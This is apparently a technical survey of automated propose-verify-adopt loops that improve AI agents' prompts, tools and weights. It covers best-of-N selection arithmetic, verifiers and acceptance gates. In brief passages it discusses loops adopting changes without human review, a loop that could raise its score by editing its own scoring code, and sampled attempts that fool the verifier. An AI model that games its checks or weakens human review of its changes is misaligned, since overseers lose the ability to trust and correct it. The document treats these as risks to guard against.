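# Automated propose-verify-adopt loops for learned agents: what selection can achieve and when the agent must be retrained

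## The loop, its parts and a worked task

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps. It reads its situation, acts, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or fails. Engineers have mostly improved agents by hand, reading through failed runs and rewriting whatever caused the failures. A growing number now automate this work with a propose-verify-adopt loop, in which one program proposes a change to the agent, another checks the changed version, and the loop keeps the change if that version passes. The loop then repeats, and no person approves the individual changes. Papers usually call this "recursive self-improvement", a looser term that also covers AI systems doing AI research.

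Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, give an example from customer service. Logs show an airline's agent cancelling bookings without asking the customer. The loop adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's instructions, a language model acting as judge approves the edit, and the edit goes live without any person having written or approved it.

### What a learned agent is

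The airline agent's state is everything it can see at a given moment, namely the conversation so far and any booking records it has pulled up. An action is what it does next, such as sending a message or calling the cancellation tool. In the standard formal treatment, which *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies to agents that work on webpages and with tools, a policy maps each state to a probability for each possible action. An attempt is one run at a task from start to finish, and its record of states and actions is a trajectory. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same agent in the same state may act well one time and badly the next, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed.

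A learned agent gets its policy at least partly from training, which adjusts the weights, the numbers inside a neural network. The agent also includes a harness, which is everything around the model: the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), tool definitions, memory, libraries of reusable skills, and the code that determines what the model sees and when it stops. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, count a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write the agent in round *t* as a pair, its models and its harness. Changing either can change the probabilities of the agent's actions. For example, the line about cancellations changed the airline agent's behaviour without changing its weights.

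### One round of the loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides the loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that generates changes, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The version in use is the incumbent, and the changed version is the candidate. It helps to split the gate further into a verifier that produces scores and an acceptance rule that turns scores into a decision.

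The proposer, usually a language model, works from evidence about the incumbent's past attempts. Wang and Qi's platform collects trajectories from live agents, sorts the failures by type (such as a wrong sequence of tool calls or outdated knowledge), and maps each type to a change in the prompt, a tool, a skill or the weights. Other proposers get much less evidence. *Veritas* (2026) describes a loop that improved a harness for writing verifiers. In the rounds where a model made the proposals, it had only aggregate counts of failures.

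The verifier takes a task and a trajectory and returns a number, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that some tasks are easier to score than others. Code can be scored by running the test suite, and a question with a known answer by comparing two strings. For open-ended scientific work, a score may take a lot of resources to produce or be unavailable. To score a whole agent, the loop averages over many attempts on a set of tasks.

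The acceptance rule compares candidate with incumbent. Gao and colleagues write its output in round *t* as *A*ₜ, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and the new incumbent Θₜ follows from it:

Θₜ = the candidate, if *A*ₜ = 1; Θₜ = Θₜ₋₁, if *A*ₜ = 0.

The true score *J* of an agent is its average score over all the tasks it might meet and over the randomness in its own runs. A candidate is an improvement exactly when *J*(candidate) − *J*(Θₜ₋₁) > 0. Because *J* can't be observed, the loop instead compares the two versions on a limited set of validation tasks. The simplest rule, which Gao and colleagues call greedy, accepts the candidate whenever its average on those tasks is higher. Plain "autoresearch" loops, in which an agent edits machine-learning code, work this way too. As *Rehearse* (2026) describes them, the agent suggests an edit, and the loop trains a model with it from start to finish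 and keeps the edit only if the measured result improves.

A rule can also depend on factors other than the score. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an agent for research problems, a candidate included four new lines of advice that the loop had distilled from its own notes. The candidate scored 0.944 on the development tasks, against 0.927 for the incumbent, and both scored 1.000 on held-out tasks, which were kept aside for measurement. But the candidate cost 2.02 times as much to run and the rule allowed at most 1.5 times, so the loop kept the incumbent. The gain was also within noise, since each figure came from a single run.

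Each round passes on the surviving version of the agent and the history of what the loop has tried. A rejected candidate leaves the agent unchanged, but its failure can still influence later proposals, so two loops with the same proposer but different acceptance rules will soon propose different things. Information can also fail to carry over for mundane reasons. In the *Infinity Machine* runs, the lessons of the first 16 problem runs never reached the system's memory because two scanning programs read only the top-level runs.

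Evidence also becomes outdated. Tan and colleagues stress that once a change alters what the agent does, the trajectories collected before it no longer describe the current agent, so the loop has to gather new ones.

In the same framework, a model diagnoses problems and proposes changes, but it cannot edit the code that scores and promotes candidates. If it could, the loop could raise its score by changing the scoring code.

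### What the loop may change

At the smallest scale, a verifier helps improve a single output. The agent attempts one task several times, the verifier scores the attempts, and the user gets the best one. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, class this as using more computation, which typically leaves no lasting change in the model once the run ends. For that reason, *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for embodied agents, does not count ordinary retrying as self-improvement. It reserves the term for a lasting package of skills in which each version builds on the previous one and on evidence of how that version performed.

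Changes to the harness persist across runs. They take effect at once, and people can read them because prompts and tool definitions are text. They also make every later run more expensive, because the model has to process a longer prompt. Changes to the weights require an expensive training run but add nothing to the cost of later runs. Tan and colleagues rank harness edits as the cheapest per unit of gain and training as the most durable.

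This report focuses mainly on loops that change the harness or the weights, since only these replace the incumbent. Picking the best single output still matters, because the selected outputs often become training data for the next version.

### What "without human review" means

Human review here means a person approving individual changes. A loop without it can still depend heavily on people, who choose the tasks, usually build the verifier, write the acceptance rule and pay for the computing. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process with no ongoing human annotation or manual correction, but explicitly allows teacher models, verifiers and reward models that people set up beforehand.

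Who writes a change is separate from who approves it, so people may even write the candidates. The *Veritas* loop ran for 32 rounds. A model proposed the edit in 12 of them and the researchers designed it in the other 20, but in every round a fixed rule decided whether to accept it. The rule accepted two edits, in rounds 3 and 4, both proposed by the model. In *Infinity Machine*, a person chose the research strategies, and that choice affected the results. The write-up therefore reports it as a change to the system's core and does not credit it to self-improvement.

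*AskALCF* (2026), a support assistant for users of high-performance computers, uses a loop similar to the one above, but with human review. Experts supply corrected answers with written reasons, the system turns these into harness changes, and each change is tested against a frozen expert reference. Human reviewers decide which changes reach production.

Some platforms use both regimes. Wang and Qi's platform lets edits to prompts, tools and skills go live automatically but requires a person to approve weight updates, partly because the verifier available for them is a learned judge that can fail without reporting an error.

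### From proof to measurement

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an early version of this idea, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, the available information about its environment, and a utility function that penalizes computing time. It then searches for a new program paired with a proof that switching to it now yields higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of adopting any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proven switch is the best one available, not just an improvement.

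However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any such system will be unable to prove some true statements, and a real machine with limited time and memory will fail to prove many more.

For today's agents, proof is impractical for a more ordinary reason. Whether a change helps depends on the model and the task, so one has to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which ought to help but may confuse the agent if the tool is suited to a different setup. The system replaces proof with a benchmark. A coding agent built on a frozen language model edits its own Python code, the benchmark scores the result, and the loop keeps every version that still works and can still edit code. Better-scoring versions are more likely to be chosen as parents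 of new versions. Over 80 rounds, with the models of that time, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench (real bug reports from software projects) rose from 20% to 50%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers several related systems that soon followed, including one that rates an agent by its line of descendants and another that rebuilds its tools while it is working.

Measurement makes the loop practical but removes the guarantee that Schmidhuber's machine provides, because the loop then compares two averages over a finite set of tasks instead of expected utilities.

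### How common such loops are, and what closes them

Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them by what improves. The largest group, 393 papers, concerns a system's behaviour in deployment, which covers single outputs, harnesses and weights updated during use. Another 340 improve the policy through a training phase, 318 improve the evaluator, and 139 automate research. The remaining 60 are about theory, limits and safety. Nearly three quarters of the papers appeared in 2026.

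Chen and colleagues also sorted systems by who validates the changes. In the first category, a person reviews each change. In the second, a machine provides the validation signal while people audit the outcome and control deployment. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes alone. They place almost all systems in the second category and few in the third. Loops that adopt changes without human review need not be rare, however, because in the second category a person typically judges only the final result and the individual adoptions go unreviewed.

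These figures describe the published literature, so they include companies' internal work only where companies have published it. The search terms targeted self-improvement, and one annotator checked the classification, which was largely rule-based.

Tan and colleagues examined 45 systems that read their own results, modify themselves and build on the modified version. In 31 of them (69%), the loop relies on a target that a machine can check against a fixed standard: executable tests in 14, an exact answer or multiple-choice key in 16, and a computed objective in one. Of the other 14, ten rely on a reward from a game or simulator, one on a learned judge, and three on an expert rubric or domain review. More than 69% of the systems therefore get feedback automatically, since a game or simulator also gives its reward without a person. But the 69% probably overstates how easily the method transfers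 to other tasks, because the count includes only systems that reported a number on a named benchmark.

### A form with ten screens

The arithmetic of these loops is easier to see in a toy task, where an agent fills in an online form with ten screens. The state is the current screen, the actions are what the agent can type or click, and each screen has one right action. A wrong action ends the attempt. The simplest verifier checks only the final result and returns 1 if the form is accepted and 0 otherwise.

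Agent A picks the right action with probability 0.5 on every screen it reaches, whatever happened on earlier screens. Agent B differs only on the tenth and last screen, where the right action is to press "submit" and B never presses it.

Real agents have messier probabilities, but some real tasks have a similarly harsh rule. *AeroRSI* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains drones to follow spoken-style instructions such as a pilot might receive, and one wrong action can end the flight in a collision.

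The first of two questions for anyone who runs a propose-verify-adopt loop on such agents is whether the loop can tell better changes from worse ones unaided. Its choices depend on the verifier and on the tasks used for scoring. Published evidence on this question is thin. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 90 self-described recursive self-improvement studies in full and found that only 60% report results on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes.

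Best-of-N selection, which draws many attempts and keeps the best, can only return behaviour within the agent's effective support, meaning behaviour the agent produces often enough to appear among the attempts one can run. Wu and colleagues observe that self-improvement in language models mainly reinforces answers the model can already give, whereas a failing flight policy often cannot produce the action it needs. Agent B has the same problem on the tenth screen. Someone or something else has to supply the missing action, and DAgger, which trains a policy on corrections in the states the policy itself reaches, is one way to teach it.

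## Choosing among behaviours the agent already produces

Best-of-N selection needs a policy that can make N attempts at the same task and a verifier that can rank them. The weights and the harness do not change, so any improvement must come from differences between the attempts.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at some task succeeds, and assume a verifier that never makes a mistake. Best-of-N then fails only when all N attempts fail. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives

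P(success with N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

An agent that solves a task one time in five has p = 0.2, and ten attempts raise its success rate to 89%. Returns diminish quickly, since an eleventh attempt matters only if the first ten all fail. With a perfect verifier, the agent can stop at the first attempt that passes instead of fixing N in advance. This takes 1/p attempts on average, or five in this case.

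Agent A has to choose correctly on ten screens in a row, with probability 0.5 each time, so each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 0.05 when N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3,066.1. Agent A therefore needs 3,067 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one accepted form.

Making hundreds of attempts at each task can raise the success rate on real tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Lite with one sample each and 56% with 250 samples each. The best single-attempt system then available solved 43%. These gains depended on automatic tests that could identify a correct sample. Where no such tests existed, selection by majority vote or a learned scoring model stopped improving after several hundred samples.

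The 56% is an average over tasks with very different values of p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the failure rate on any one task falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires, but the benchmark average can fall much more slowly, as a power law, because of a long tail of tasks on which a single attempt almost never succeeds. Suppose that half the tasks in a benchmark have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.001. Ten attempts solve nearly all of the easy half and about 1% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. A thousand attempts solve 63% of the hard half and bring the average to 82%. If the curve is still rising after a thousand attempts, some of the remaining tasks have a small p, but we can't tell from the curve which tasks have p = 0.

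### What best-of-N can return

Best-of-N only returns attempts that the policy made, so a behaviour the policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however highly the verifier would have scored it. Selection can make a behaviour that does occur at most N times likelier, because an attempt must be among the N draws to be selected, and an attempt of probability q appears there with probability at most N × q. Best-of-8, for example, can make an attempt at most eight times likelier.

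Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how far selection moves the policy as a whole. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become and averages it over the new policy's outputs. The divergence is zero when two policies are identical and infinite if the new policy ever does something that the old one never does. For best-of-N,

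KL(best-of-N ‖ base) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The proof places all possible outputs along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score, giving each a stretch as long as its probability under the base policy. Sampling from the base policy is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-N is the same as picking N random points and keeping the rightmost. A single random point has density 1 everywhere, and the rightmost of N has density N·vᴺ⁻¹ at position v. The KL divergence of the second density from the first is the integral of N·vᴺ⁻¹ · ln(N·vᴺ⁻¹) from 0 to 1, which equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. Replacing a point's exact position with the stretch it fell in discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence, so the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy is at most this value.

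The bound on the divergence is about 1.2 for N = 8 and 3.6 for N = 100. Several earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it can be far too high. Their example is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, which also describes agent A on a single screen. The divergence in this case never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however large N becomes, because the policy can do no more than choose the good output every time. A small divergence is usually desirable because it means that the system keeps most of the base policy's other abilities.

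A language model, however, normally gives some positive probability to every sequence of words it is allowed to write, so almost nothing lies strictly outside its support (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). In practice, selection is limited to the model's effective support, the behaviours likely enough to turn up in the samples drawn. For a behaviour to have a 95% chance of appearing among N samples, its probability must be at least about 3/N, which is 0.03 for 100 samples and 0.001 for 3,000. Effective support therefore depends on the sampling budget as well as the policy. Wahi notes that a larger sample is also more likely to include rare attempts that fool the verifier, scoring well without solving the task.

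### Selecting on every screen

Agent A can produce every action it needs and fails only because it must get ten screens right in a row. Suppose a check can judge each screen separately and the system can reset a screen after a wrong action. If the agent draws up to eight actions per screen, it fails a screen only when all eight are wrong, which has probability 0.5⁸ = 1/256. It then gets through all ten screens with probability (1 − 1/256)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96. This takes at most 80 actions, compared with about 6,100 for the 3,067 whole attempts, which average two actions each.

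| Samples (N) | Agent A, N whole attempts | Agent A, N actions per screen | Agent B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 52% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 96% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 99.98% | 0% |

The advantage grows with the length of the task. On a form with twenty screens, a 95% chance of completing it would take about 3.1 million whole attempts. Selection on every screen would need nine samples per screen, up from eight for the shorter form.

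Agent B never presses "submit", so p is 0 and 1 − (1 − 0)ᴺ is 0 for every N. Selection on every screen gets B to the last screen about 97% of the time, but all eight samples there are wrong. If the verifier gave credit for each completed screen, the average score would rise from one screen to almost nine, yet the system would still not have submitted a form. Even if B pressed "submit" once in a million tries, as a real language model might, it would need about three million samples on that screen for a 95% chance of pressing it at least once.

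Selecting among an agent's actions adds no new actions, but it can assemble whole attempts that the agent would almost never make by itself. With eight samples per screen, selection on every screen raises agent A's probability of a flawless run from 1/1,024 to 0.96, nearly a thousandfold. Selecting among eight whole attempts could raise it at most eightfold. When selection happens on every screen, the N-fold limit applies to each screen separately, and the factors multiply over the ten screens. Someone who had watched agent A for a few hundred attempts would probably never have seen it complete a form, and could fairly describe the completed form as new behaviour, even though agent A routinely takes each action in it. The common summary that best-of-N creates nothing new therefore holds only for whatever is being selected, whether single actions or whole attempts.

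This kind of selection needs a verifier that can judge a single step, which is often harder than judging a finished result. It also needs a state that the system can restore. Code in a repository is easy to restore from a copy, but a sent email or a drone crash cannot be undone. The system can avoid having to restore the state by choosing between actions before it carries any out, but the verifier then has to predict what each action would do.

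### Selecting among whole policies

The pool can also consist of complete policies, such as earlier versions of an agent. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call their method for this generalized policy improvement. It uses the value Qᵢ(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following old policy i. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In each state, the combined policy takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies:

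π(s) = the action a that maximizes maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

With exact values, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state, and strictly better than all of them when no single one is best everywhere. Suppose one old agent completes every tax form and fails every insurance form, another does the reverse, and both kinds of form arrive equally often. Each agent alone succeeds half the time. The combined policy follows whichever agent has the higher value on the current form, so it always succeeds.

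The guarantee weakens quickly when the values are estimates. If they are off by at most ε, the combined policy may fall short of the best old policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2, which is more than the range of a pass/fail score, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The rule also accounts for only one switch between policies, because each value assumes that a single old policy will handle everything after the next action. For example, one old agent might be able to complete only the first five screens of the form, and another only the last five. Together they can produce every action needed, but every value on the first screen is zero because neither agent could finish from there. The rule can't distinguish good actions from bad ones until the fifth screen. A check on every screen, with samples from both agents, would solve this form at once.

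Barreto and colleagues remark that their theorem adds little when policies improve in sequence and the newest is better than its predecessors everywhere, because one can then discard the old ones. A propose-verify-adopt loop doesn't guarantee this, because its acceptance rule usually compares averages, and a version with a better average can still be worse on some tasks. This is an argument for keeping an archive of old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

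### Selectors that make mistakes

Most single steps have no perfect verifier. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests selection without one, using agents that work in a computer terminal. At every turn, a language model, the generator, proposes N actions, and another model, the selector, reads the conversation so far and picks one. Only the chosen action runs, so the system never has to restore an earlier state.

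They also derive the condition under which this helps. Let V(s) be the value of carrying on from state s as the generator normally would. The sampling gain g(s) is the expected value of the best of the N candidates, minus V(s). The selection error ε(s) is the expected difference in value between the best candidate and the one that the selector picks. With J for the true score, π for the generator's policy and π_N for the policy with selection,

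J(π_N) − J(π) = E[g(s) − ε(s)] / (1 − γ),

where E is an average over the states that the agent visits when it uses selection. Selection at every turn therefore improves the policy exactly when the average gain from sampling exceeds the average selection error.

On agent A's last screen, with eight candidates, V is 0.5 and the best candidate is right with probability 0.996, so the gain is 0.496. A selector that chose at random would have an error equal to that gain, so it would improve nothing. On agent B's last screen, all the candidates are equally useless, so the gain is zero and even a perfect selector could only break even. Modest errors also add up over a long task. If the check on agent A's screens passed one wrong action in twenty, and the agent kept drawing candidates until one passed, it would get each screen right with probability 0.95 and the whole form right with probability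 about 0.61.

The experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, with four runs of each configuration. The generator K2-Horizon-375B passed 73.3% of its attempts without selection, 77.9% with four candidates per turn and 76.7% with eight. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B passed 47.5% without selection, 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. Two candidates per turn made almost no difference. With selection the agents finished in 40–50% fewer turns, but the generator and the selecting model together wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text as the generator did alone.

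In one task the agent had to write a C program that behaved the same as a compiled one. All four ordinary runs failed without writing the required file. At turn 47 of a run with selection, six of the eight candidates went on analysing the compiled program, one checked whether Python was installed, and one began a draft of the C program. The selector chose the draft, and the run passed. Selection can also cause the agent to fail a task that the generator would have solved alone. In a data-merging task that all four ordinary runs passed, five candidates used the required labels but did not run their scripts. The selector instead chose a candidate that had run its script but used the wrong labels, and the attempt failed.

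Both selectors were stronger models than the generators, with pass rates above 80% on the same benchmark. Part of the gain may therefore come from the selector's own knowledge of how to do the task. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a weaker selector, so their results don't show what an agent could gain by choosing among its own actions.

A robotics study comes closer to that case, because its verifier learns from the agent's own record. Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026), in *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, start with a policy trained by behaviour cloning to copy human demonstrations. They let the robot attempt a task 60 times, label each attempt a success or a failure, and train a small network on these records to predict, from the state and the proposed action, whether the attempt will succeed. The robot then draws ten candidate actions from the policy at each decision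 and carries out the one the network rates most likely to succeed, without any change to the policy's weights.

On five tasks with a two-armed robot, such as handing over a hammer or putting the cap on a pen, success rates rose by 25 to 80 percentage points. The reported average improvement is 49%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the individual gains are rough estimates, but they are unlikely to be due to chance at this size.

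In one simulated task, an agent must pass through a wall by either a wide gap or a narrow one, and the human examples use both equally. Small random disturbances make the narrow gap risky, and the policy alone succeeds 59% of the time. The success rate rises to 90% when a verifier that has learned from the failures chooses among 30 candidates at each step. This is mostly because the agent now favours the wide gap, which the policy could already use.

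Three of the study's other results bear on when this works.

- Some policies that had trained for a long time on a single task became almost deterministic, so that ten candidates were ten copies of one action. Attarian and colleagues had to stop training early to keep enough variation to select from.
- Verifiers that had learned from a different policy's attempts did not clearly help, even on the same task.
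- In a test on 11 simulated tasks with a general-purpose robot model, best-of-10 raised the average success rate from 25.5% to 56.3%, but another method raised it to 75.3%. This method uses the verifier's gradient to adjust the action while the policy is generating it, so it can reach actions that the policy would hardly ever have proposed. It is therefore no longer pure selection.

### Failures that repeat on every attempt

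Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designed a coding agent, SEA, around the limits of selection. Its base model is frozen, but its harness can change, as can the probability of adding each of a short list of strategy instructions to the prompt. Every change has to pass a gate, a statistical test that limits the total risk of adopting harmful changes.

Sengupta argues that such gates can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces, and therefore cannot help on some tasks. Some failures are random, and another attempt may succeed. Others are systematic, meaning the model returns the same partly correct patch however often it tries, so there is no better one to pick. The problem is worse when the only score is solved or unsolved at the very end, because every attempt then scores zero and the gate cannot tell which came closest.

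A model that gets the whole patch wrong may still reliably find the faulty place in the code and write a one-line edit that applies cleanly. SEA therefore selects among small edits, much as agent A selects on every screen. The model proposes several different one-line edits to the best patch so far. The system discards those that don't apply, tests the rest, keeps the most promising and repeats. The model also sees a list of failed edits, which pushes it towards new ones.

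This search needs a score for each partial patch, and using the benchmark's own tests for that would spoil them as a measure of success. So a model reads the bug report and writes small test scripts. SEA keeps a script only if it fails on the unrepaired code, because a script that already passes can't detect the bug. A patch's score is the share of these scripts that pass after it is applied. The benchmark's tests run once, at the end.

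Sengupta ran SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that people had checked. For two strong models, Sengupta also did a control run with the same scaffolding and all of SEA's algorithms switched off. GLM 5.2 solved 24 tasks in the control run and 28 with the algorithms on, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 and 34. Three weaker models gained one to four tasks, but Sengupta compared them with a bare agent, so the scaffolding may account for part of their gains.

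Each figure comes from a single run, and one result gives an idea of the noise. On GPT-5.5, a configuration with only one of the algorithms switched on solved 36 tasks, more than the full system. According to the logs, its gate had accepted no edits, so it had in effect repeated the control run, which solved 29. Two runs of practically the same agent therefore differed by seven tasks, more than either of the controlled gains. All five models moved in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but its size remains unknown.

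Sengupta also tried plain best-of-2 by itself and then dropped it from the system. That run solved 26 tasks, three fewer than the control run. According to the logs, it never made a second attempt, and more of its patches failed to apply. Since no selection took place, the result is not evidence against best-of-N.

### Telling a rare success from an absent one

No configuration of SEA solved ten of the 52 tasks, and Sengupta concludes that more search would not move them. Whether that follows depends on how many failures it takes to rule out a rare success. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, N attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that is still compatible with N failures, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this probability equals 0.05:

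p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 100 attempts without a success, p could still be as high as 3%, and after ten, as high as 26% (the approximation gives 30%).

Sengupta lists 13 configurations for GPT-5.5, with one run each. If we treat these, roughly, as 13 attempts by the same agent, then 13 failures are compatible with any success probability p up to about 21%. A task that the agent solves 15% of the time would fail 13 times in a row with probability 0.12. The model may well be unable to solve some of the ten tasks, but these runs are not enough to distinguish those tasks from ones it would solve if given 50 attempts.

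The test takes many samples when applied to whole attempts at a long task. Agent A would fail 3,000 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 3,000 failures are only just enough to distinguish it from agent B. Agent B reaches the last screen in one attempt out of 512, so 3,000 attempts would test its behaviour there only about six times. Placing the agent directly on the last screen and sampling from there takes far less compute. Agent A will press "submit" within a few tries. If agent B has not pressed it after 300, its probability of doing so is below 1%, and changing the prompt or training the agent to produce the missing action is a better use of resources than further retries.

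The test assumes that the attempts are independent. An almost deterministic policy, like some of the robot policies above, produces N near-copies of one attempt, so a hundred failures carry about as much information as one. In that case one should raise the sampling randomness and count again. The test also assumes that the verifier recognises success. A verifier so strict that it rejects correct answers because of their formatting produces the same row of zeros as an agent that never finds the answer. Reading a few of the failed attempts is usually enough to tell which is the cause.

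## Proposing changes to prompts, tools and code

If the weights stay fixed and the agent never produces the action it needs, that action has to come from the proposer. In most current loops, the proposer is a language model that reads records of the agent's runs and writes a change. The change may be a line in the prompt, a skill file (instructions the agent loads for one kind of task), a tool, or control code that runs around the model.

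### From failed runs to a candidate

*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for proposing a skill file. The agent first attempts a set of tasks, and the verifier separates successes from failures. For each failed run, a model writes a short summary of the root cause. A program groups similar summaries, and the model describes what goes wrong in each group, at what point in the run, and which rule would prevent it. The successful runs then go through the same process. Finally, the model compares each failed run with the most similar success on the same type of task and notes what the agent did in the success but not in the failure.

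A model drafts a skill file from these notes. The loop runs the agent on separate tasks with and without the draft, and counts how many failed tasks the draft fixed and how many successful ones it broke. A model uses these cases to advise which passages to keep, remove, add or emphasise, and the next draft follows that advice. After a fixed number of rounds, the loop returns the draft with the highest number of fixed tasks minus broken ones. All eight base models that Ma and colleagues tried scored higher on held-out tasks, by 3.3 to 10.1 percentage points on average.

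Other proposers may edit any part of the harness. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model first lists the parts it can change and what each one affects. Every proposal must specify the behaviour it targets, the runs that support it and the component to edit. The loop then runs the incumbent and the candidate on at least five tasks chosen to exercise that behaviour or to reveal damage elsewhere. Average held-out performance rose by 7.6% to 13.6%, depending on the harness. The search used at most 200 task runs and model sessions, whereas the three rival methods had budgets of 300 to 4,800 task runs.

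A loop can only choose among the edits proposed to it, so diagnosing failures correctly matters more than running many rounds. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that a cheaper proposer model could run more rounds on the same budget but misdiagnosed failures more often and produced worse harnesses. Proposers with no record of earlier edits also kept rediscovering similar fixes.

### One added rule for agent B

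Agent B reaches the last screen of its form in one run out of 512, so a log of 5,000 runs contains about ten that reach it. In all of them, every field is filled in and the page shows a submit button, but the agent does something else. Its probability of pressing submit on that screen is 0, so sampling more runs would never produce a submission. A language model that reads those runs can add "press submit when every field is filled" to the prompt. If B's model follows that line every time, the probability rises to 1.

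Comparing failures with similar successes would not have produced this rule, because B has no successes. The proposer has to get the rule from the text on the page, documentation, or what it already knows about forms. If the button had no label or documentation, the proposer could only guess and test.

The edited agent still guesses on the first nine screens, so a whole attempt succeeds only one time in 512. A hundred test runs would all fail with probability 0.82. An acceptance rule that counts finished forms would then discard a correct edit because the results would not differ from the incumbent's. Starting the tests on the last screen, much as Xu and colleagues choose tasks to suit each edit, would show the edit's effect on the first run. Selecting among eight samples per screen raises the edited agent's completion rate to 97%.

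*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* by Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) describes a similar repair. Their system, RSEA, keeps a short text containing a strategy, skills and worked procedures, and puts it before each task. The model that does the tasks also rewrites this text based on its own runs. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a seven-billion-parameter model usually failed tasks that required examining an object under a lamp. The rewritten text included a rule to use the desk lamp before examining anything, and success on these tasks rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. Unlike B, the original agent sometimes succeeded, so retrying would eventually have worked too.

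Across all ALFWorld tasks, success rose from 64.6% to 69.3%, but success on cleaning tasks fell by 6.5 points, probably because the added text stays in the model's context even when it doesn't apply. On three other benchmarks, covering web research, customer service and online shopping, a larger model did about as well with RSEA as without it. These test sets had only 30 to 100 tasks, so a modest gain might not have shown up.

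RSEA adopts a text only if it beats the unedited agent on separate validation tasks, and otherwise leaves the prompt unchanged. Another method in the same comparison keeps whatever notes it writes, and its shopping score was 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the agent without notes. Such harm seems to be common. In the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), most proposals after the first rewrite of a prompt made the agent worse.

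### How much new behaviour an edit can add

A frozen model M gives each action a probability M(a | h, s), which depends on the state s and on the text h that the harness supplies. Best-of-N keeps h fixed, but an edit replaces it with h′, which can raise an action's probability from practically 0 to close to 1. The edited agent is still limited to what the model can do under some prompt, but its behavior may be very different from before.

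Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, measured how often this happens. They ran agents up to 128 times per task with the original harness and with one produced by an automatic search. They distinguish elicitation, where the agent succeeds more reliably on tasks it could already sometimes solve, from expansion, where it solves tasks it had failed on every attempt.

One test question asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. The agent could search a document collection twice. The original harness used the second search to repeat the question, and in 128 attempts the agent never found the passage about the producer, George Litto. The new harness instead searched for the name found by the first search. The agent then found the passage in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. After 128 failures, the old success rate could have been at most about 2%, so the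 new harness made a behaviour outside the agent's effective support routine.

Such cases were rare on the hardest questions of that benchmark, HotpotQA. With the original harness, the eight-billion-parameter model solved 70.7% of them at least once in 128 attempts. With the harnesses found by two searches, it solved 70.7% and 73.2%, while a model four times as large solved 78.1% with the original harness. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share of questions solved at least once stayed at 73.2%.

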